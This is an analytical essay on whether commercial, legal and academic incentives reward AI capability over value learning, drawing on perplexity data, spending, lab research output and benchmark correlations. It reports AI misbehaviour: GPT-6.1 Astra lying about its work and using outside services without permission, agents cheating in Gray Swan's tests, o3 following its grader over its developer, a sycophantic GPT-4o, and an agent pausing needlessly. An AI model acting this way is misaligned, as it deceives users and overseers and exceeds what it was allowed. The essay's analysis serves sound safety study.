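OpenAI has tracked its base models' perplexity since at least 2019 but kept the results private until November 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the results would show competitors where the company stood, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He wants developers to agree on limits and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

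The figures are losses on a small amount of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability a model gives to the right next token rises from 37% to 47%.

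Most of that fall is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

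Yet OpenAI's products improved a great deal during the slow period. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase therefore concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. This looks like evidence that OpenAI had moved its effort away from prediction.

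The flat stretch may only show that OpenAI's work on prediction was going badly. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, the flat stretch is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted to work on, and the steep fall in 2026 shows that OpenAI never gave up on better prediction.

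### What the yardstick leaves out

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses and explaining why he wouldn't rely on them alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

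Kaplan set the losses beside Anthropic's internal index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples from his post, all of them OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and has a clearly lower prediction loss, while o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

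Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a similar pattern. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compares 19 of them, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35–75%) would have happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text, which partly addresses the criticism that OpenAI's figures only reflect more training on code.

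So Kaplan is right that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. But his index measures capability, so these comparisons can't show how much effort went into values. Much of the later training used checkable rewards, and progress seems to have been fastest where developers had built training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities began improving faster at about the time developers started using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length. It finds no such acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and suggests that recent training has not focused on those conditions.

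Rival companies also adopted this kind of training at different times. In a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that each company had just scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the method spread because it produced better models, which is how the optimists expect alignment methods to spread, but it mainly taught the models to solve problems.

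A limit based on perplexity would change these incentives again. Kaplan warns that developers who can't improve their base models will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, capping measured work would push effort towards other work. Here, that other work includes the kind of reinforcement learning during which o3 increasingly followed its grader over its developer when the two conflicted. A cap on prediction could therefore produce models that are less guided by what people want, unless developers also changed what the later training rewards.

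Kaplan proposes tracking AI models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would help people notice danger, but none would reward a company for a model that better serves its users' considered preferences.

### What the money buys

The leading American companies don't publish separate budgets for pre-training and later training, let alone for value learning. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, has disclosed more. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for later training. According to the company's 2025 paper in *Nature*, turning the base model into R1 took about 147,000 more chip-hours, which is 5.5% of the pre-training total. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported that later training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training.

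Other companies may have gone much further. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, estimates that training on checkable rewards was almost at the scale of pre-training for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. These figures all leave out the experiments that precede a final run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of released models. The estimate doesn't show how many of those experiments concerned values.

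Collecting evidence about what people want takes a lot of labour, but prediction also needs careful work on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A company therefore gains a lot by choosing and filtering its documents.

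Companies also spend heavily on human judgement. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which sells training data made by people, had revenue of more than \$1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI had \$870 million. Only some of this money paid for preference data, meaning comparisons between answers, because such firms also sell worked solutions and difficult problems written by experts. Their revenue from preference data could therefore be far lower than these totals.

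Companies were meanwhile preparing to spend similar sums on environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on them over the following year. An environment can reward both capability and value learning. One that simulates travel booking, for instance, might check both that the flight exists and that the traveller would have wanted it. Only the first check is easy to automate, so spending on environments probably favours capability.

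Companies seem to want to go beyond checkable rewards. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on the later stages of training at OpenAI, discusses a move in 2026 from checkable rewards towards "messy user utility". Raschka thinks checkable rewards drew most of the attention in 2025 and 2026, so the move may be recent. The optimists predict such a move because customers want agents for jobs that no short program can check.

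A useful record would show how many chip-hours and how much staff time companies spend on experiments, grouped by what the reward measures: the next word, a checkable answer, an immediate human judgement or a human judgement made weeks later. If the third view is right, experiments that use delayed judgements would receive almost nothing. Companies could publish each group's share of the total without revealing their methods.

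### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, a promise outsiders could compare with its spending. It announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that would have four years to work on the problem.

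OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that staff never learned how the company would calculate the share.

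The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, that fifth would be 2% of the new total, and the share used in any one year would be smaller still. Keeping the promise would have taken a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grew, so its failure to do so is stronger evidence of its priorities.

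People at OpenAI may well have meant the pledge sincerely, and it would have helped with recruitment and reputation either way. Once it was public, those benefits no longer depended much on how many chips the team received each month, because nobody outside the company could check. The same chips could serve customers or train the next product. Leike's team had no customers to argue for it, because it was working on a problem that might not arise for years. The episode fits the pessimists' account well, although OpenAI continued alignment work in other teams, including the experiments on o3 and on beneficial traits. The company hasn't published what share of its computing power that work receives.

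Staff numbers are just as uncertain. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety across companies, universities and charities. OpenAI alone employed several thousand people. The comparison somewhat understates the work on value learning, because an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions does value learning but isn't counted as a safety researcher.

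### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

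Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Companies more often add safeguards and release the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, when tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Customers' needs alone could explain the decision. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts needs a true record of what the agent did, and the optimists would expect a company to hold back a model that can't provide one. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, which limited what it gave up. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. According to Davis (2026), who summarised the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI planned to use the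 same base model for further research, so the expensive pre-training was not wasted. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

A company could hold back a deceptive agent for purely commercial reasons, but it would have to think a scandal fairly likely. As an invented example, suppose a company with sales of \$4 billion a month delays a model by six weeks, and the model would have raised sales by 5%. The company loses \$300 million in revenue, or \$150 million if serving customers costs 50 cents per dollar of sales. If a scandal over the agent's deception would cost it 3% of a year's sales, or \$720 million after serving costs, the delay pays for itself when it lowers the chance of a scandal by more than about 21 percentage points.

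Reputation mattered more than usual at the time. Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems "going rogue". The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei had joined other industry leaders earlier in September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Releasing a model that had become more deceptive a few weeks after that call would have been embarrassing if the test results had leaked.

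The best evidence that OpenAI acted from conviction is how it handled internal work that customers couldn't see. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote in November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling reporters that the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". A company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to stop internal work, though it might still have stopped if it feared that its own agents would damage its systems. Altman and Brockman also had a reason to emphasize the competitive disadvantage, since they were asking rivals to accept limits too.

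OpenAI's records could be better evidence of these motives than its statements are. If it set the pass mark for honesty before anyone saw GPT-6.1's results, commercial pressure had less opportunity to influence the decision. Its sales forecasts would show how much revenue it expected to lose by holding the model back. Logs of internal use would be especially useful, because a model that finishes long tasks unaided is valuable to researchers. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 freely for its own work after judging it unfit for customers, concern about customers, courts or reputation probably explains the decision better than a commitment to honesty does.

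The decision differs sharply from the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025, when users' approval outweighed testers' doubts. This time, OpenAI had that public failure to learn from. Also, people enjoyed being flattered, at least for a few days, but hardly anybody enjoys finding that an agent has lied about its work. Shelving a model that users loved in trials but that harmed them slowly would be a harder test for OpenAI.

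### Asking too little and asking too much

GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's requirements, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes its reception as mixed. It scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Theo Browne, who tried it before release, prompted it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later it had paused for his input on which of two obscurely named video files one of its own subagents was writing to, which he had no way of knowing.

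GPT-6.1 failed because it didn't ask permission when it should have, and the needless interruptions may be an overcorrection, though there is no direct evidence of that. The two faults show why "ask before acting" is only a proxy for what users want. A user wants an agent to check before it sends her files to an outside service, but to choose file names by itself. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs a model of what she cares about. Building that model is an ordinary kind of value learning, and one that companies can sell. Customers will notice needless interruptions at once, and OpenAI can expect to hear about them long before it hears about misused files.

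### Cheating that buyers would miss

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheated in its tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios. The last column below adds an illustration, which assumes that a business carefully checks ten of an agent's jobs each month and that the agent cheats on those jobs as often as it does in the tests.

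| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Cheats the business would find each month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6.3 |

Ordinary jobs probably give models fewer chances to cheat, so real rates should be lower. A business using either of the last two models would still soon notice a problem. But a business choosing between GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 would need to check about 340 jobs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten jobs a month from each, that would take almost three years. Customers can therefore penalise a company whose agents cheat half the time, but few could detect, and so reward, a reduction from 4% to 1%.

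Something other than individual buyers' experience may therefore explain OpenAI's low figure. A very large customer could run thousands of checks. OpenAI might also have reduced cheating because of its own release tests, which had just stopped GPT-6.1. The tracker can't have been the reason, because Gray Swan launched it after GPT-6.2 came out. However, OpenAI could have expected somebody to publish such a comparison.

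Google's two models differ by almost 55 percentage points. Google's reputation and legal position are the same for both, so they can't explain the gap by themselves. The models' names suggest that Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and Google may have improved its training since then. Google has also sold its Flash models as fast and cheap, and customers who choose on price may put up with more cheating, or never look for it.

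Usage data would help to decide between these explanations, but the companies' user counts are too coarse. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app in November. These figures combine many models, and most of the users were chatting, not delegating work to agents. OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models, publishes usage by model. Researchers could compare each model's share before and after Gray Swan released its results, allowing for price changes and new launches. If programmers leave the models that cheat most, buyers had lacked this information and will act on it. If usage doesn't change, either they already knew or they don't mind enough to switch.

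### Lawsuits over harm to users

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers don't notice, or even enjoy at first. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

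The October suits came after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, so they can't have caused that decision. Earlier suits might have made its leaders more cautious, but those concerned what a chatbot tells vulnerable people, whereas GPT-6.1 failed as an agent. The suits are more relevant to the harm that the third view emphasises, which leaves the customer satisfied.

How strongly the risk of lawsuits affects training depends on how much the company expects to pay. Suppose a more approving chatbot would earn an extra \$200 million a year, and each successful claim costs \$10 million in damages and fees. A company interested only in profit would choose the approving version unless it expected more than 20 successful claims a year. Most people harmed by flattery will never sue. A man who loses touch with his sister after a chatbot takes his side may not connect the two, and he would have difficulty proving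 the connection if he did. Lawsuits therefore give companies much more reason to prevent severe, provable harm than to learn what is good for their users.

Lawsuits may also push companies toward the wrong remedy. A company can show a judge age checks, warnings and refusals more easily than it can show that its model better understands what a distressed user needs. Researchers could investigate which of these the law encourages by comparing the dates of complaints with the dates of changes to OpenAI's training rewards and release tests, and by checking whether the changes applied to adults who had no grounds to sue. OpenAI doesn't publish those records, but the attorneys general can ask a court to order the company to hand them over.

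## What benchmarks, conferences and careers reward in research

University researchers have no products to sell, so the market pressures on OpenAI or Google affect them only indirectly. But they need to publish, get cited and find their next job. If those rewards also favour work with quick, countable results, universities will do little to make up for what companies neglect.

### What papers present as good

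*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers justify their work to one another. The team took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Conference papers are short, so authors must choose what to stress, and acceptance affects how others evaluate a researcher. The team read the main framing sections of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality its authors presented as desirable.

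| What the paper mentions | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any need of society | 32% |
| Any possible harm | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

These papers all predate ChatGPT, and "performance" is broader than prediction. It would also include a preference-training paper's claim that labellers preferred its model. The 96% therefore supports Christiano's point that people pursue what they can measure, but it doesn't show what they were measuring. The division between universities and companies was also blurring, with the share of these papers that had a company author rising from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

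Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values and built word lists to find the same values automatically. The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged sentences that were correct with the share of relevant sentences that were flagged. Researchers in fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. Those in interdisciplinary fields, such as the study of how people use computers, more often stressed openness and said less about novelty and efficiency.

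So the emphasis on performance extends beyond a hundred famous papers, although it varies by field. But word lists may exaggerate it. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic methods and found that these favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed more subtly. A word list can easily include "outperforms", but not every way a researcher might express concern for what patients would want from a diagnosis.

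### Counting safety papers

The topics researchers choose to study may be better evidence than how they advertise their work. In 2026 a language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four categories: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

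| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Most safety papers aren't about value learning. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 concern interpretability and 457 concern alignment training, the closest category to value learning. Those 457 make up 0.8% of all the papers the three conferences accepted.

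The classifier could be wrong in both directions. Many papers on ordinary capability now use the word "alignment", and if 2% of non-safety papers were misclassified as safety papers in 2026, they would make up more than a fifth of the 8.3%. The classifier could also label a paper on making chatbots more helpful as general capabilities, although that is a kind of value learning. The rise from 0.3% is too large for a small, steady error rate to explain, but the figure for alignment training is only a rough guide.

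By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that papers matching keywords on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, explainability, security and safety, made up about 8% of those accepted at each of four large conferences in 2025. At most of these conferences, the share had hardly changed since 2019. The two counts are compatible because fairness and privacy were established topics long before most researchers took up AI safety. Safety research may have grown partly at the expense of these topics rather than of work on capability.

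Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted safety research across far more journals and conferences than these few. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. It extended the data to 2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket* and again got about 2%, even though the number of safety articles had grown by 312% since 2018. ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety because there was no standard one, and refined it by having staff label articles. The definition is deliberately wide and includes topics such as data poisoning and gender bias, so the share for value learning must be well below 2%.

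Safety papers may make up a small share of accepted papers because researchers find the topic less interesting or don't know how to make progress on it, even if the field doesn't penalise work on it. Testing for reviewer bias would require comparing acceptance rates for safety papers and other papers of similar quality, which can't be done with counts of accepted papers alone.

### Citations and careers

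ETO found that the average safety article from 2018–2023 had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. This suggests that safety work doesn't damage careers, since its papers would probably attract fewer citations if it did. A handful of famous papers can't explain the gap. Across 45,000 safety articles, 12 extra citations each come to 540,000. The InstructGPT paper had about 13,000, so it would take some 40 papers cited as often to make up the difference.

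The citations may be due to who wrote the papers rather than their topic, though, because well-known organisations get cited more whatever they write about. ETO reports an average of 99.7 citations for safety articles with a Microsoft author, compared with 48.1 for all safety articles with an American author. If such organisations write a larger share of safety research than of AI research in general, they would raise the average for safety articles. A doctoral student at a little-known university can't count on the same attention, and because citations are so unequal, an ordinary safety paper may get far fewer citations than the average.

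The conference data are a better sign that working on safety helps researchers' careers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had one. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, but most of the growth came from people outside the organisations that exist to promote this work. They presumably expected safety papers to help their careers, or at least not to harm them.

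Pay could still favour work on prediction. A researcher who publishes on preferences may find an academic post as easily as one who works on prediction, yet receive a much lower offer from industry. Comparing job offers to new graduates with similar publication records would show whether this happens, and would be far better evidence than citations.

### What companies choose to publish

Safety and reliability made up a larger share of companies' papers on generative AI (16%) than of universities' (12%), according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study examined 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. It divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

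Strauss and colleagues are more worried about which safety topics companies study. They found that company research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks in use, such as medical errors, persuasion and misinformation. But the universities' figure was only 6%, so both neglected these subjects. Dividing the counts for some of these topics by each group's total output shows where they differ:

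| Topic, by keyword | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation a third as often. A customer who gets an invented fact may cancel her subscription, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. Critch's argument about unprofitable problems would predict this pattern. However, the numbers are small (24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation), and the keyword search misses papers that use other words.

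The last row doesn't fit a purely commercial explanation. Universities had no product to protect, yet they studied sycophancy and related behaviour just as rarely. Perhaps they lacked data, since companies seldom share records of real conversations. Strauss and colleagues also think concern about extinction drew attention away from everyday harms at both universities and companies. Their data end a month before OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and much of the best research on sycophancy came later.

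Publications are also an imperfect record of what companies work on. Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and a safety team may have more freedom to publish than a team working on the next product. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, but the fall may mean either that Anthropic reduced its safety work or that its product teams started writing more posts.

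### The scores that developers report

Developers announce a new model with a table of benchmark results, and researchers then compete to beat those results. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on each of nine common capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported |
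|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 responsible-AI results. Stanford HAI acknowledges that they also run safety tests, but each company chooses its own, so outsiders can't compare the results. A researcher who improves a model's mathematics can compare its score with those several rivals report. There is no such shared score for how well a model understands what users want, so researchers who improve that will find it harder to show that their work beats anyone else's.

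More reporting would help only if the benchmarks measured value learning. Several of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks concern dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and none directly tests whether a model learns what a particular person wants.

### When a safety score measures capability

A benchmark can have "safety" or "alignment" in its description and still mostly reward capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to check. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and the same spread, then found the weighted sum on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This sum is the model's capability score:

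$$\text{capability of model } i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models twice, by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are out by one place, so the correlation is

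$$1 - \frac{6 \times (1+1+0+1+1)}{5 \times (5^2-1)} = 80\%$$

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
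| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI grader rates highly | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 62% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

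A high correlation means developers can expect a better score from building a more capable model. If a research manager hoped to encourage honesty by offering a bonus for progress on TruthfulQA, her staff could earn it by training a larger model. About half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied had this problem. They call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing".

A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, which may or may not be worth measuring. A strongly negative correlation means more capable models did worse. This is almost inevitable for WMDP, since a model that knows more biology also knows more that could be misused. The result for sycophancy is more worrying, because a model can be capable without flattering people.

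Scores on MT-Bench and Arena, the two benchmarks closest to preference training, both rose with capability. Optimists can take this as evidence that better prediction brings models closer to what people prefer. Ren and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are so similar to capability tests that they give researchers little reason to work on anything other than capability. Both may be right about the easy part of value learning. A voter on Arena who asks for working code will prefer the model that can write it, but her vote is weak evidence of whether the model would serve her considered preferences.

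The difference between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI matters more for value learning, because ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong and MACHIAVELLI tests whether it avoids doing it. More capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. The base model trained on complaint letters has the same gap between identifying what people consider wrong and avoiding it.

### How far to trust the correlations

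Preference training can raise benchmark scores substantially even when those scores correlate highly with capability across models. Suppose a small base model scores 2 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark and a large one scores 5, and preference training adds 4 points to each. The trained models score 6 and 9, which still tracks their capability perfectly, although preference training added 4 points and the extra size only 3. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. It closely tracked accuracy across models (95.5%), but it can still be useful for comparing ways of calibrating the same model. Researchers who keep the base model fixed can therefore learn something about preference training from MT-Bench. But when companies compare finished products, buyers can't tell how much of a score came from preference training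 and how much from the base model.

The correlations are also imprecise. Even if all 26 models were independent, a correlation of 62% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80%, and many of the models came from the same few families. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann's later comparison of 102 models found no rise in sycophancy over time, which is difficult to reconcile with a strong tendency for more capable models to flatter more, unless developers have since trained against it.

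*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies the same question to newer tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024–25. It measured general capability by giving every model the same questions, rather than relying on scores that developers had published. The estimated correlation between misalignment and R-Judge, a test of how well models recognise risks in records of what agents did, was 0.41 on 18 models but 0.23 when seven more were added. A correlation from one group of models may therefore not hold for the next.

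### Values without an answer key

Better benchmarks for values would change what researchers compete over, but they are hard to build. A benchmark is a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, and scoring is usually straightforward for factual questions. On average, about 3% of the items in popular datasets have wrong labels, but people can find and correct these mistakes because the questions have right answers.

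LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. Some researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas as benchmarks. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The numbers are the same, but many people would pull the switch and refuse to push. Philosophers use the pair to explore why the cases seem different. A benchmark needs a correct answer to each case, so its designers would have to settle that question first.

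LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because values always belong to somebody, so researchers have to say whose they mean. This makes part of the problem easier, because people can report their own preferences. A woman can say whether she prefers a 10 a.m. flight to a 6 a.m. one, and a benchmark could test whether a model predicts her choices from her earlier ones.

Testing becomes difficult again when people disagree or change their minds. Suppose 60% of people want a blunt reply to some question and 40% want a gentle one. A model that always gives the blunt reply will satisfy 60%, and no single reply can do better. The designers could ask the model to predict the split instead, but that would test its knowledge of public opinion, which is predictive capability again. To test value learning, they would have to see whether the model finds out which kind of person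 it is talking to and acts on that. To test it against considered preferences, they would also have to ask that person again much later. Stanford HAI adds that a measure of fairness suited to hiring may be wrong for medical diagnosis, so even a good test might not carry over to another use.

### Who decides what counts as aligned

Someone, often a company, still chooses which judgements to treat as correct. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a claim such as "this training method aligns the model" mixes an observation with a value judgement. Bai and colleagues, for example, let their labellers decide what was helpful. If people often underrate the help they get from long, careful answers because such answers are tiring to read, a highly rated model may be less helpful than it looks, and the training method less successful. Dung objects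 that papers rarely present their results as depending on such assumptions.

He thinks this matters more because a few profit-seeking companies do much of the leading alignment research. They could publish alignment research that improves their image while avoiding approaches that would hurt sales, which he calls "alignment washing". They could also steer the whole field towards their own priorities, as tobacco companies did when they selectively funded researchers who denied that smoking causes cancer.

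Dung offers this as a risk and doesn't measure how often it happens. Publication data give it some support. In Strauss and colleagues' data, companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and universities' papers averaged 22, so companies have a great deal of influence over what others study. But most safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no detected link to the companies or to the main safety funders, which suggests the field is less dependent on them than Dung fears. He also accepts that companies should keep doing alignment research, since they would probably spend the money on capability otherwise.

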